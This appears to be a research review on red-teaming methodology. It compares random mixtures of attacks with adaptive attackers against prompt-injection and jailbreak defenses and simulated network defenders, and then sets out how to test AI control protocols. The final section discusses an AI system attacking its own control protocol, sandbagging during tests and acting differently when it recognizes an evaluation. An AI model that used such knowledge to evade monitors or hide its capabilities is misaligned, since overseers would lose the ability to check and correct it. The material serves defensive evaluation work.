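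The original evaluations of the twelve defenses mostly used small sets of known attack strings or weak optimizers not fitted to the defense. In the AgentDojo tests, the fixed attacker had one injection, while the search could make up to 800 queries. A well-chosen random mixture would contain several attacks with different weaknesses and could also make 800 attempts. Nasr and colleagues did not test one, so their results do not show how far the search would have beaten it.

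A mixture would probably have done better than the single injection, but the results give reasons to doubt that it would have matched the search. The standard injection failed completely on GPT-5 Mini, so repeating it would not have helped. The search could also use details of MELON that no attack written beforehand would have taken into account.

Nasr and colleagues left out defenses that make the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the scenarios they chose, injected text could not have changed the plan, so every attack would have failed. Attackers gain nothing from adapting or mixing attacks where these defenses apply, but the defenses suit only some tasks, because an agent often needs to read something before it can decide what to do.

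### Separating adaptation from repetition

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on small models in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They tested an undefended model and seven defenses, and recorded the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive attack against each. On Qwen3-4B, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and the best adaptive attack 41.8%, a gap of 20 percentage points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points.

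These gaps may overstate the advantage of adaptive attacks. Because adaptive attacks need far more resources to run, He and colleagues tested them on only 40 cases, which they had selected as vulnerable, but tested the fixed attacks on 420. They also compared attacks individually, so the figures do not show how many cases the fixed attacks would have broken together.

In its developers' tests, the defense RETA kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%. They trained it on attacks from a model that earned extra reward for new strategies, and taught it to check whether each action serves the user's request. So an adaptive attacker doesn't always win, though other defenses have looked just as strong until someone designed an attack specifically for them.

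Adaptive attackers also usually make more attempts than fixed ones, so repetition may account for part of their lead. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) provides data that help separate the effect of adaptation from that of repetition. In its benchmark, an attacking model has up to 15 attempts to make a defending model break a rule, for example by revealing a password. The attacker keeps a record of its attempts and the replies, while the defender has no memory of earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles in 21 scenarios, for 945 contests in total.

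| Defender | Broken on the first attempt | Broken within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The abstract that Jain and colleagues published with the machine learning conference ICML gives slightly higher figures for 15 attempts, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

Repetition alone could produce much of this rise. If every attempt had a 0.8% chance of success, attackers would win about 11% of contests within 15 attempts, close to the measured average of 11.4%. They would also have won about eight of the 945 contests on the first attempt, but they won only three that way. This difference suggests later attempts were better than early ones, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

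A separate experiment gives much clearer evidence that learning from earlier attempts can make a large difference. In three scenarios, Jain and colleagues compared an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies with one that could not. Both had up to 15 attempts. The first attacker won 13 of 36 contests, and the second won none of 36, which means its true success rate is probably below about 8%.

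However, the attacker without a record was a single model working from the same instructions every time. It may have kept writing similar attacks, which a mixture of different designs would have avoided.

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) also held the number of attempts equal. The benchmark hides injections in business services such as email and customer records, where an agent will read them while doing an ordinary task. Across 96 scenarios, it compared a single attempt, up to three attempts with the same injection, and up to three attempts by an attacker that could rewrite the injection after each failure.

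| Goal of the injection | One attempt | Same injection, three attempts | Rewritten, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an attacker's link in the agent's answer | 80.0% | 82.5% | 90.0% |
| Change the content of a message or record | 47.1% | 73.5% | 82.4% |
| Change who receives a message or task | 22.7% | 36.4% | 45.5% |
| All 96 scenarios | 55.2% | 68.8% | 77.1% |

Repeating the injection added 13.6 percentage points overall, and rewriting it added another 8.3. The 95% interval for the gain from rewriting runs from −4 to +21 points, so rewriting may have made no difference. When the injections also contained an explicit instruction to the agent, the fixed injection did better and the gain from rewriting shrank to about 4 points.

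The two experiments' results probably differ because their attackers had different opportunities to learn from failure. Dingeto and Leeney's attackers had three attempts, which left at most two failures to learn from, and the first injection succeeded in over half of the scenarios. Jain and colleagues' attackers had 15 attempts at tasks where the first attempt almost never worked. Neither experiment included a random mixture of attacks, and Dingeto and Leeney's control repeats one injection.

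### Knowing the target

An attacker can't choose the best response to a defense without knowing which defense it is. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) measures the value of this knowledge using published records of injections hidden in the skill files that agents load. The records cover six injection templates and five models, though not every model faced every template. The simulated attackers chose templates based on half of the runs and were scored on the other half.

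| Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Always uses the most common template | 70.3% |
| Learns one template to use on all five models | 70.2% |
| Learns the best template for each model | 80.6% |

Adaptation can improve on a fixed attack only if there is a better attack to find. Learning a single template for all the models gained nothing because the most common template was already the most successful. A random mixture that gave any weight to weaker templates would have had a lower average success rate than that template.

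The ten-point gain from knowing the target is uncertain. Nearly all of it came from GPT-5.4-mini, where success rose from 54% to 96%, and GPT-5.4, where it rose from 50% to 63%. Success fell slightly on GPT-4o. The runs for different templates also used different settings. When Bhatti and Vaddina matched the runs more closely, the gain shrank to between 1.3 and 3.8 points. In their most careful comparison, its size depended on how they weighted the settings.

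Knowing the target reduced detection more reliably than it raised the success rate. GPT-5.4 visibly recognized the injection in 3% of runs with the template chosen for it, compared with 23% with the common template. Someone who wants to attack again may value avoiding detection more than a slightly higher success rate.

Jain and colleagues found that attacks fitted to one model often fail on another. They replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests, unchanged, against all three defenders. Replays succeeded 67% of the time against the model the attacker originally faced, but 12% of the time against the other two. Attacks found against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, while attacks found against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

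A random mixture of recorded attacks may be strong against the model they were recorded against but weak against its replacement. An adaptive attacker who has to prepare on a different model faces the same problem, so access to the real target, or a good copy, matters. OpenAI's GPT-Red, for example, had this access and could test drafts on each defender before submitting a final attack.

Adaptive attackers can benefit from variety too. Against each defender, the three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. But together they had three times as many contests, so part of the increase may come from the extra attempts.

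### Learned attackers in simulated networks

Research on network defense compares fixed and learned attackers more directly. A common test is CAGE Challenge 2, a simulation of a company network with 13 machines. The attacker starts on an employee's computer and tries to disrupt a critical server. The defender can inspect machines, set up decoys, remove malicious programs and restore machines to a safe state.

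The simulation comes with two scripted attackers. B-Line heads straight for the server, while Meander takes over every machine in one part of the network before moving to the next. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) compared these scripts with attackers trained by reinforcement learning against two strong defenders. CardiffUni won the original competition, and KEEP is a newer agent designed to work on different networks.

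They trained one attacker with the simulation's usual rewards and another with rewards for each step of progress toward the server. They also tested versions of the network in which attackers could flood machines with traffic and break in with less risk of detection. The table shows the share of time steps in which the attacker disrupted the server.

| Attacker | CardiffUni, original network | KEEP, original network | CardiffUni, new actions | KEEP, new actions |
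|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-Line or Meander | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Learned, usual rewards | 3% | 0% | 24% | 15% |
| Learned, rewards for progress | 65% | 0% | 73% | 60% |

Both scripts scored 0%, so a random choice between them would also have scored 0%. On the original network, the learned attacker had the same actions as the scripts and still disrupted the server most of the time against CardiffUni. That defender has a separate policy trained against each script and a simple rule for choosing between them, which may leave it unprepared for other attacks.

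Feedback accounted for most of the difference. Against CardiffUni on the original network, changing only the rewards raised the learned attacker's success rate from 3% to 65%. But against KEEP, neither learned attacker could disrupt the server until it had the new actions.

The attackers also had ideal conditions for learning. Each trained for 12,500 simulated episodes against a defender that never changed, and Potteiger and colleagues kept the best of four training runs. An attacker would rarely get that many attempts on a real network, but might if it could practice on an accurate copy of the network and its defender.

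The attacker's advantage disappeared when Potteiger and colleagues retrained the defender, KEEP, against a learned attacker and both scripts. The attacker's success rate fell from 63% to 0% with both new actions available, and from 71% to 8% with only the stealthier break-in. KEEP did slightly worse than before against the scripts, though they still never disrupted the server. The attacker did not train again after this, so KEEP could stop it as a fixed attack it had already trained against.

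Defenders transfer fairly well between the two scripts, Meander and B-Line. In *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025) trained a defender against each script and tested it on the other. Rewards in this simulation are negative, so scores closer to zero are better. The defender trained on Meander scored −15.9 against B-Line, and the one trained on B-Line scored −20.8 against Meander. For comparison, separate agents from Cardiff University, whose design won the competition, scored −13.2 against B-Line and −16.3 against Meander.

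Training on one script prepares a defender reasonably well for the other, so testing with both adds less than it seems to. The scripts take different routes but have similar weaknesses. A list of attacks can therefore look varied to the person who wrote it and still fail to test a defender against a very different attacker.

### Defenses that respond

The results so far mostly come from defenses that stayed the same during the attack. Jain and colleagues also tested defenders that could remember earlier attempts in the same contest. In three scenarios with Claude Opus as the attacker, memory reduced the attacker's wins from 31 to 17 out of 54. Rewriting the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing conversation didn't restore its advantage, and it won only 8 of 54.

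No published experiment appears to compare a random mixture of attacks with a learning attacker, given equal budgets, against a defense that responds to attacks. The closest tests each lack part of this comparison.

| Test | Attacker that does not learn | Equal number of attempts | Responding defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner tests by Horal and colleagues | Rotates through several attacks | Yes | No |
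| Attacker with or without a record, Jain and colleagues | One model, no record of earlier attempts | Yes | No |
| Repeated or rewritten injection, Dingeto and Leeney | Repeats one injection | Yes | No |
| Defender with or without memory, Jain and colleagues | None | Not applicable | Yes |

Learning attackers did better in the tests with equal attempts, although the gain in Dingeto and Leeney's test was too small to be certain. But all of these tests used fixed defenses, and game theory also predicts that learning should win against a fixed defense if the attacker has enough time. The case for random mixtures against a responding defense therefore rests on theory and on evidence that defenders can mislead or outlast some learning attackers. The memory test shows that a responding defense can hurt an adaptive attacker, but it doesn't show whether a mixture would have lost less.

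### Conditions that favor each attacker

The table assumes that the mixture contains attacks of reasonable quality, except where it states otherwise.

| Condition | Attacker favored | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The defense is fixed and the attacker has many attempts | Adaptive | Later successes repay the early failures |
| The defense's reactions reveal partial progress | Adaptive | The attacker can improve an attack step by step |
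| The attacker sees only success or failure | Adaptive, when choosing from a short list | The record shows which attacks work but gives little help in inventing new ones |
| The attacker can practice on an accurate copy | Adaptive | Failed attempts have no consequences |
| Every attack on the list fails against this defense | Adaptive | No choice of probabilities can rescue the mixture |
| One attack is known to be best and the defense cannot respond | Neither: repeat the best attack if each target allows one attempt | Mixing adds weaker attacks, and learning has nothing to find |
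| Attacks fail on different targets and each target allows several attempts | Random mixture, over an attacker who repeats one attack | Another attack may break a target that the first cannot, though an adaptive attacker who switches can do as well |
| The defender can predict the attacker's next choice | Random mixture | A record of past attacks does not reveal the next draw, though a well-designed learner loses little |
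| The defender can fake signs of success | Random mixture | False results do not affect which attack comes next |
| Detection ends the campaign after a few attempts | Random mixture, unless the attacker has practiced elsewhere | The attacker has no time to learn |
| Untrusted text cannot influence the agent's actions | Neither | No injection can succeed, however the attacker chooses it |

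## How to build a red team for a defense or an AI control protocol

A red team can prove that an attack works, but it can't rule out attacks it didn't try. Apart from sampling and scoring errors, its success rate is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, so a weak red team makes any defense look strong. Carlini and colleagues likewise note that even adaptive attacks give only an upper bound on a defense's robustness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that failing to find risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when the red team had limited access or resources.

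### How much a weak red team can miss

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization FAR.AI, tested two sets of fixed attacks. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly from public sources. One set had 1,000 random combinations of these components, and an experienced red teamer chose 500 combinations for the other. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

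| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal attacks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The random combinations identified the right weak areas. Across the areas tested on Grok and Gemini, the two sets' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. But a developer who saw only the random results would have greatly underestimated how easily an expert could break either model. Somebody also has to choose good attacks for a random mixture to draw from.

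Finding no universal attacks in a sample doesn't rule them out. If a share p of the combinations is universal, the chance of finding none in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls below 5% only when p exceeds about 3/n (the rule of three). With 1,000 draws, up to about 0.3% of the combinations could still be universal. The components allow over 100 million combinations, so hundreds of thousands could be universal. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that search against the live target, which they describe as particularly effective against the most robust models.

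A red team's failure to break a defense is stronger evidence of safety if the team breaks weak defenses much more often than strong ones. Kaur (2026) quantifies this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a red team would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. The team is then nine times as likely to fail against the acceptable system, so its failure is strong evidence of safety. If it would also break the acceptable system 85% of the time, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against that system as against the unsafe one.

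Testers can estimate the first rate with a positive control, a system they know to be vulnerable. A simple choice is the same defense with part of it switched off. If the red team can't break that version, its failure to break the full defense is only weak evidence that the defense works. Kaur finds that laboratories often build these controls but almost never report the red team's success rate against them.

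### Run both attackers and report the stronger result

Every result is a lower bound, so the highest one is the most informative. A random mixture and an adaptive attacker are useful together because each does well under conditions where the other does badly.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) compared a random mixture of simple attacks with adaptive attackers against fixed models. The mixture picked one of eight standard templates at random for each query. One adaptive attacker used a language model to rewrite the prompt after each reply, and another used the target's gradients. Each attacker had ten queries for each of 200 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests on which each attacker succeeded, averaged over ten random seeds.

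| Model | Random mixture | Rewriting | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, trained on examples | 50% | 42% | 31% |
| Tulu 3, then trained on preferences | 67% | 75% | 52% |
| Tulu 3, then trained by reinforcement learning | 90% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 97% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 98% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 83% | 75% | 67% |

The mixture did better on three of these models, and the rewriting attacker did better on the other three. On three more models, they scored within a point of each other. A tester who ran only one of the two would have underestimated at least one model's weakness by 11 or 12 points.

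The rewriting attacker was a small model that was given only the reply to each attempt and whether the attempt had worked, so a better adaptive attacker might have beaten the mixture in every comparison. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that adaptive attacks outperform all others. When a mixture does better than an adaptive attacker against a fixed defense, the tester should suspect a fault in the adaptive attacker. One remedy is to let that attacker start from the attacks in the mixture.

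Reporting the highest of several attackers' success rates tends to overstate how strong the best attacker is, because the winner is often partly lucky. If four attackers all have a true success rate of 45% and each makes 100 attempts, the highest measured rate will be about 50% on average. Testers can remove this bias by rerunning the winner on new cases and reporting that result.

### State who moves second and what each side knows

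There is little official guidance on these choices. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on AI evaluation, excludes red-team testing. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft practices for benchmarks and states that consistent practices for AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge.

A test plan should state whether the defense is fixed or responds to attacks, because the order of moves has the largest effect on which attacker should win. It should also state what the attacker knows, what the operators can see and how quickly they can respond. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* similarly advises developers to state what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they are considering and what they assume.

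By default, the attacker should know how the defense works. Carlini and colleagues base this rule on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a replaceable key is public. A defense may keep each fresh random draw secret, but the attacker should know the probabilities. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) follows this rule for all but one of the defenses it tests. It identifies the exception, which the researchers lacked the resources to attack adaptively.

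*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) specifies the targets, the attacker's knowledge and the measures of success before the test. It also states what each outcome would mean, which makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away.

If the defense adapts to attacks, each attacker needs a fresh copy. Otherwise the defense may adapt to the first attacker in ways that also help it stop the second. The same model may also have different safeguards on different platforms, so GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends a separate report for each major deployment.

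### Give every attacker the same budget

An adaptive attacker that gets 800 attempts will usually beat a mixture that gets one, even if adapting itself doesn't help. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives every technique in a category the same number of queries to the target. The limit represents the cost of queries and the risk that repeated suspicious queries will attract attention.

Attackers given the same number of queries can use very different amounts of computation. On Tulu 3 after preference training, the rewriting attacker broke more requests in ten queries than the mixture did. But Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the mixture needed about half as much computation as the rewriting attacker to break half of the requests, while the gradient attacker needed almost 13 times as much as the mixture. Testers should therefore fix the number of queries and report the computation, or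 do the reverse. They should also report any practice on the target before the test, because an attacker may have made a thousand practice attempts that its final score doesn't reflect.

A third attacker, which sends each request repeatedly without changing it, is a useful baseline. If neither the mixture nor the adaptive attacker beats it, their designs have added nothing. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request 50 times to Llama 2-7B, with settings that made the model's answers highly variable, and succeeded on 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison on the same requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88%, though with a different judge.

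### Hide some attack families from the defense's builders

Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a defense with only the attacks used in its training. Bullwinkel and colleagues' defender was weak against jailbreaks people had shared online, and such a test would not have revealed this.

The tester should hide whole families of attacks, because two prompts from the same family may exploit the same weakness. The difference in success rates between known and hidden families shows how much of the defense's apparent strength is limited to attacks its builders had seen. Kaur includes this difference in a reporting template for red teams. A new NIST program applies a similar rule to ordinary benchmarks. It tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

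An attack family is no longer hidden once the builders use its results to improve the defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares a final adaptive attack to the final test of a trained model on unseen data. By that analogy, testers need a new hidden family for each round of changes.

Attacks that worked on robust models are good candidates for the list. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* found that they were particularly likely to work on weaker models, while attacks that worked on weaker models transferred less readily to robust ones.

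### Record the random draws

The tester should draw attacks from the mixture with a random number generator and record each seed (the generator's starting value), so that anyone can reproduce the sequence of attacks and check that the tester didn't discard an unlucky one. The tester should choose the seeds before the test and keep them secret from the defense's operators until it is over.

Testing with one random seed is not enough, because the results can change with the seed. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a tool that screens AI-assisted biological design for hazards. With the seed chosen in advance, the tool raised no false alarms on randomly generated harmless sessions. But with 12 of the 20 seeds tested, one of its checks wrongly flagged one session in 60. The order of targets also affects an attacker that learns as it goes, so *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026)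 runs its learning attackers on the same requests in five different orders and averages the results.

### Report more than an average

A single success rate hides differences that matter to whoever has to fix the defense. A full report gives at least four results.

| Result | What it estimates | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of each family | How well an attacker does with that family alone | Whether the families break the same targets |
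| Random mixture | How well an attacker does without knowing which family is best | The strongest family |
| Union | How many targets fall if the attacker can try everything | How many attempts that takes |
| Adaptive attacker | How well an attacker does with feedback | Weaknesses it never looked for |

A mixture's average success rate hides the worst case. If three attack families succeed 2%, 2% and 62% of the time, an even mixture succeeds 22% of the time, and a reader who sees only that figure will badly underestimate an attacker who knows which family to use. Reporting each family's rate separately solves this problem. The mixture's rate is still useful because it applies to an attacker who doesn't know which family is best, or who faces a defender able to predict a fixed choice.

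Averages over targets can hide differences in severity in the same way. The five tasks that CAISI averaged in its test of repeated injections ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. A low success rate on the most damaging task may matter more than a high rate on the email task.

Human attackers can succeed more often than a union of automated attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues compared human attackers with the best automated attack and with the union of six automated attacks. The humans succeeded on more than 70% of requests against defenses that had held automated attacks to single-digit success rates. Part of the difference may come from the format, since the humans could use several turns and the automated attacks had only one.

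All of these results depend on the judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight judges to the same replies and found that the choice of judge and cutoff could change the success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. A judge can also be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look more robust. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on both systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet it reports a success rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. This happens because the judge counts more failures as successes on the first system and misses more successes on the second.

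Checking a sample of replies by hand shows how often automated judges err. Timm and colleagues labeled 600 replies and found that their judges counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. If an attack's true success rate were 1%, judges with those error rates would report about 3%, and three quarters of the reported successes would be false. When success is rare, testers should check every apparent success by hand.

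### Set the mixture's weights from measurements

In the two-by-two example, equating two rates was enough to find the weights with the highest guaranteed success rate. For a larger table, the tester can use linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. Write sᵢⱼ for the measured success rate of family i against setting j, qᵢ for the family's weight and v for the guaranteed rate. The program is to maximize v subject to

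q₁s₁ⱼ + q₂s₂ⱼ + … + qₖsₖⱼ ≥ v for every setting j,

q₁ + q₂ + … + qₖ = 1, and qᵢ ≥ 0 for every family i.

Suppose an operator can use an input filter, an output filter or a retrained model, and a red team has three families of attack. The success rates below are invented.

| Attacker's choice | Input filter | Output filter | Retrained model | Guaranteed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised text | 60% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
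| Persuasion | 20% | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| Role-play | 30% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Even mixture | 36.7% | 36.7% | 40% | 36.7% |
| Computed mixture | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |

The program weights disguised text and persuasion at 40% each and role-play at 20%. This mixture guarantees 8 points more than the best single family but only 1.3 points more than the even mixture.

Sampling error can easily wipe out that last gain. The 95% margin of error for a success rate s measured over n independent attempts is about

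1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n).

With 100 attempts per cell, a rate near 45% is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and a rate near 20% by about 8. Suppose the red team measures 27% for disguised text against the output filter when the true rate is 20%. The program then shifts some weight from persuasion to disguised text and role-play, and predicts a guaranteed rate of 39%. The new mixture's true rate against the output filter is 36.1%, so the computed weights do worse than equal weights.

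More attempts shrink the margin of error, but slowly. For rates near 45%, reducing it to 2 percentage points takes about 2,400 attempts per cell, or over 21,000 for this small table. With less data, equal weights over the good families are a reasonable default, and the program is most useful for finding families that should clearly get much more or less weight. Because the program favors cells with lucky results, the tester should remeasure the chosen mixture on new attempts.

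A tester should not drop an attack just because it failed 100 times. By the rule of three, its true success rate could still be about 3%. That rate is negligible when other attacks succeed 40% of the time, but if the defense holds every other attack to 1%, this one might be the best on the list.

These margins assume independent attempts, but attempts built from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. A common correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per template and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 attempts from ten templates give only as much information as 53 independent attempts, and the margin grows from 10 points to about 13.

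Each attempt in an adaptive campaign depends on the ones before it, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many attempts it contains. If a single campaign of 100 attempts fails, the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate of such campaigns is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. If ten separate campaigns all fail, the limit is 26%. *Composable Trust for Language Models* ran its adaptive attacker on 30 scenarios with up to ten attempts each. Even if the attacker failed in all 30, the limit would be almost 10%.

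Weights also go out of date when the defense changes. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* ranked 30 attacks by their success on one set of requests, then used that ranking on new requests with at most five attempts each. Against GPT-5.2 without an added defense, the top-ranked attack broke 36% of the requests and the top five together broke 77%. The ranking became less reliable once the researchers added a defense that reconstructs the intent behind a request. Using a language model to reorder the attacks for each request then raised first-attempt success by 19 points, compared with three points without the defense. Learning from results during the test also helped most when the old ranking no longer fit. A red team should therefore remeasure its table after any major change to the defense, and run an adaptive attacker that can correct for outdated weights.

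### Testing an AI control protocol

The same rules apply to an AI control protocol, but the attacker is the AI system itself. It may get very few attempts, because a detected failure can lead its operators to restrict it or shut it down. The main result should therefore be the success rate on a single attempt, with each trial starting fresh.

The union can greatly overstate such an attacker's chance of success. In the example with 100 targets, the three weak attacks together broke 90, but an AI with one attempt and no way to tell which attack would work on the target would succeed only 30% of the time. The union is still useful as a list of weaknesses to fix.

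An adaptive attacker with one attempt has to adapt beforehand. If the AI could plausibly learn how the protocol works, or practice on something similar, the red team should have the same opportunity before making one scored attempt. The test should also cover an AI that doesn't know which safeguards are in use. In the invented table, an attacker who knows the operator's setting succeeds 50% to 60% of the time, while one who doesn't can guarantee only a 38% success rate. The difference measures how much the protocol relies on keeping its setting secret. The setting is easiest to keep secret if the operator draws a new one each time.

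A red team needs many trials to show that single attempts rarely succeed. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, it needs 299 independent trials without a success, and for 0.1% it needs almost 3,000. A thousand attempts within one campaign can't replace these trials, because linked attempts aren't independent.

The success rate of a single attempt understates the danger if an attacker can make several attempts before anyone responds. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have an 18% chance of at least one success. The red team should measure how long operators take to notice a failure and act on it, and how many attempts fit into that time. It should also report how often the protocol interrupts honest work, since operators may switch off a protocol that interrupts it too often.

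The model that plays the attacker may not try its hardest, which would make the protocol look safer than it is. A positive control, in which the model attacks a deliberately weakened protocol, can reveal this if the model fails there too. But Kaur points out that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, so success against the weakened version doesn't guarantee full effort against the real one.
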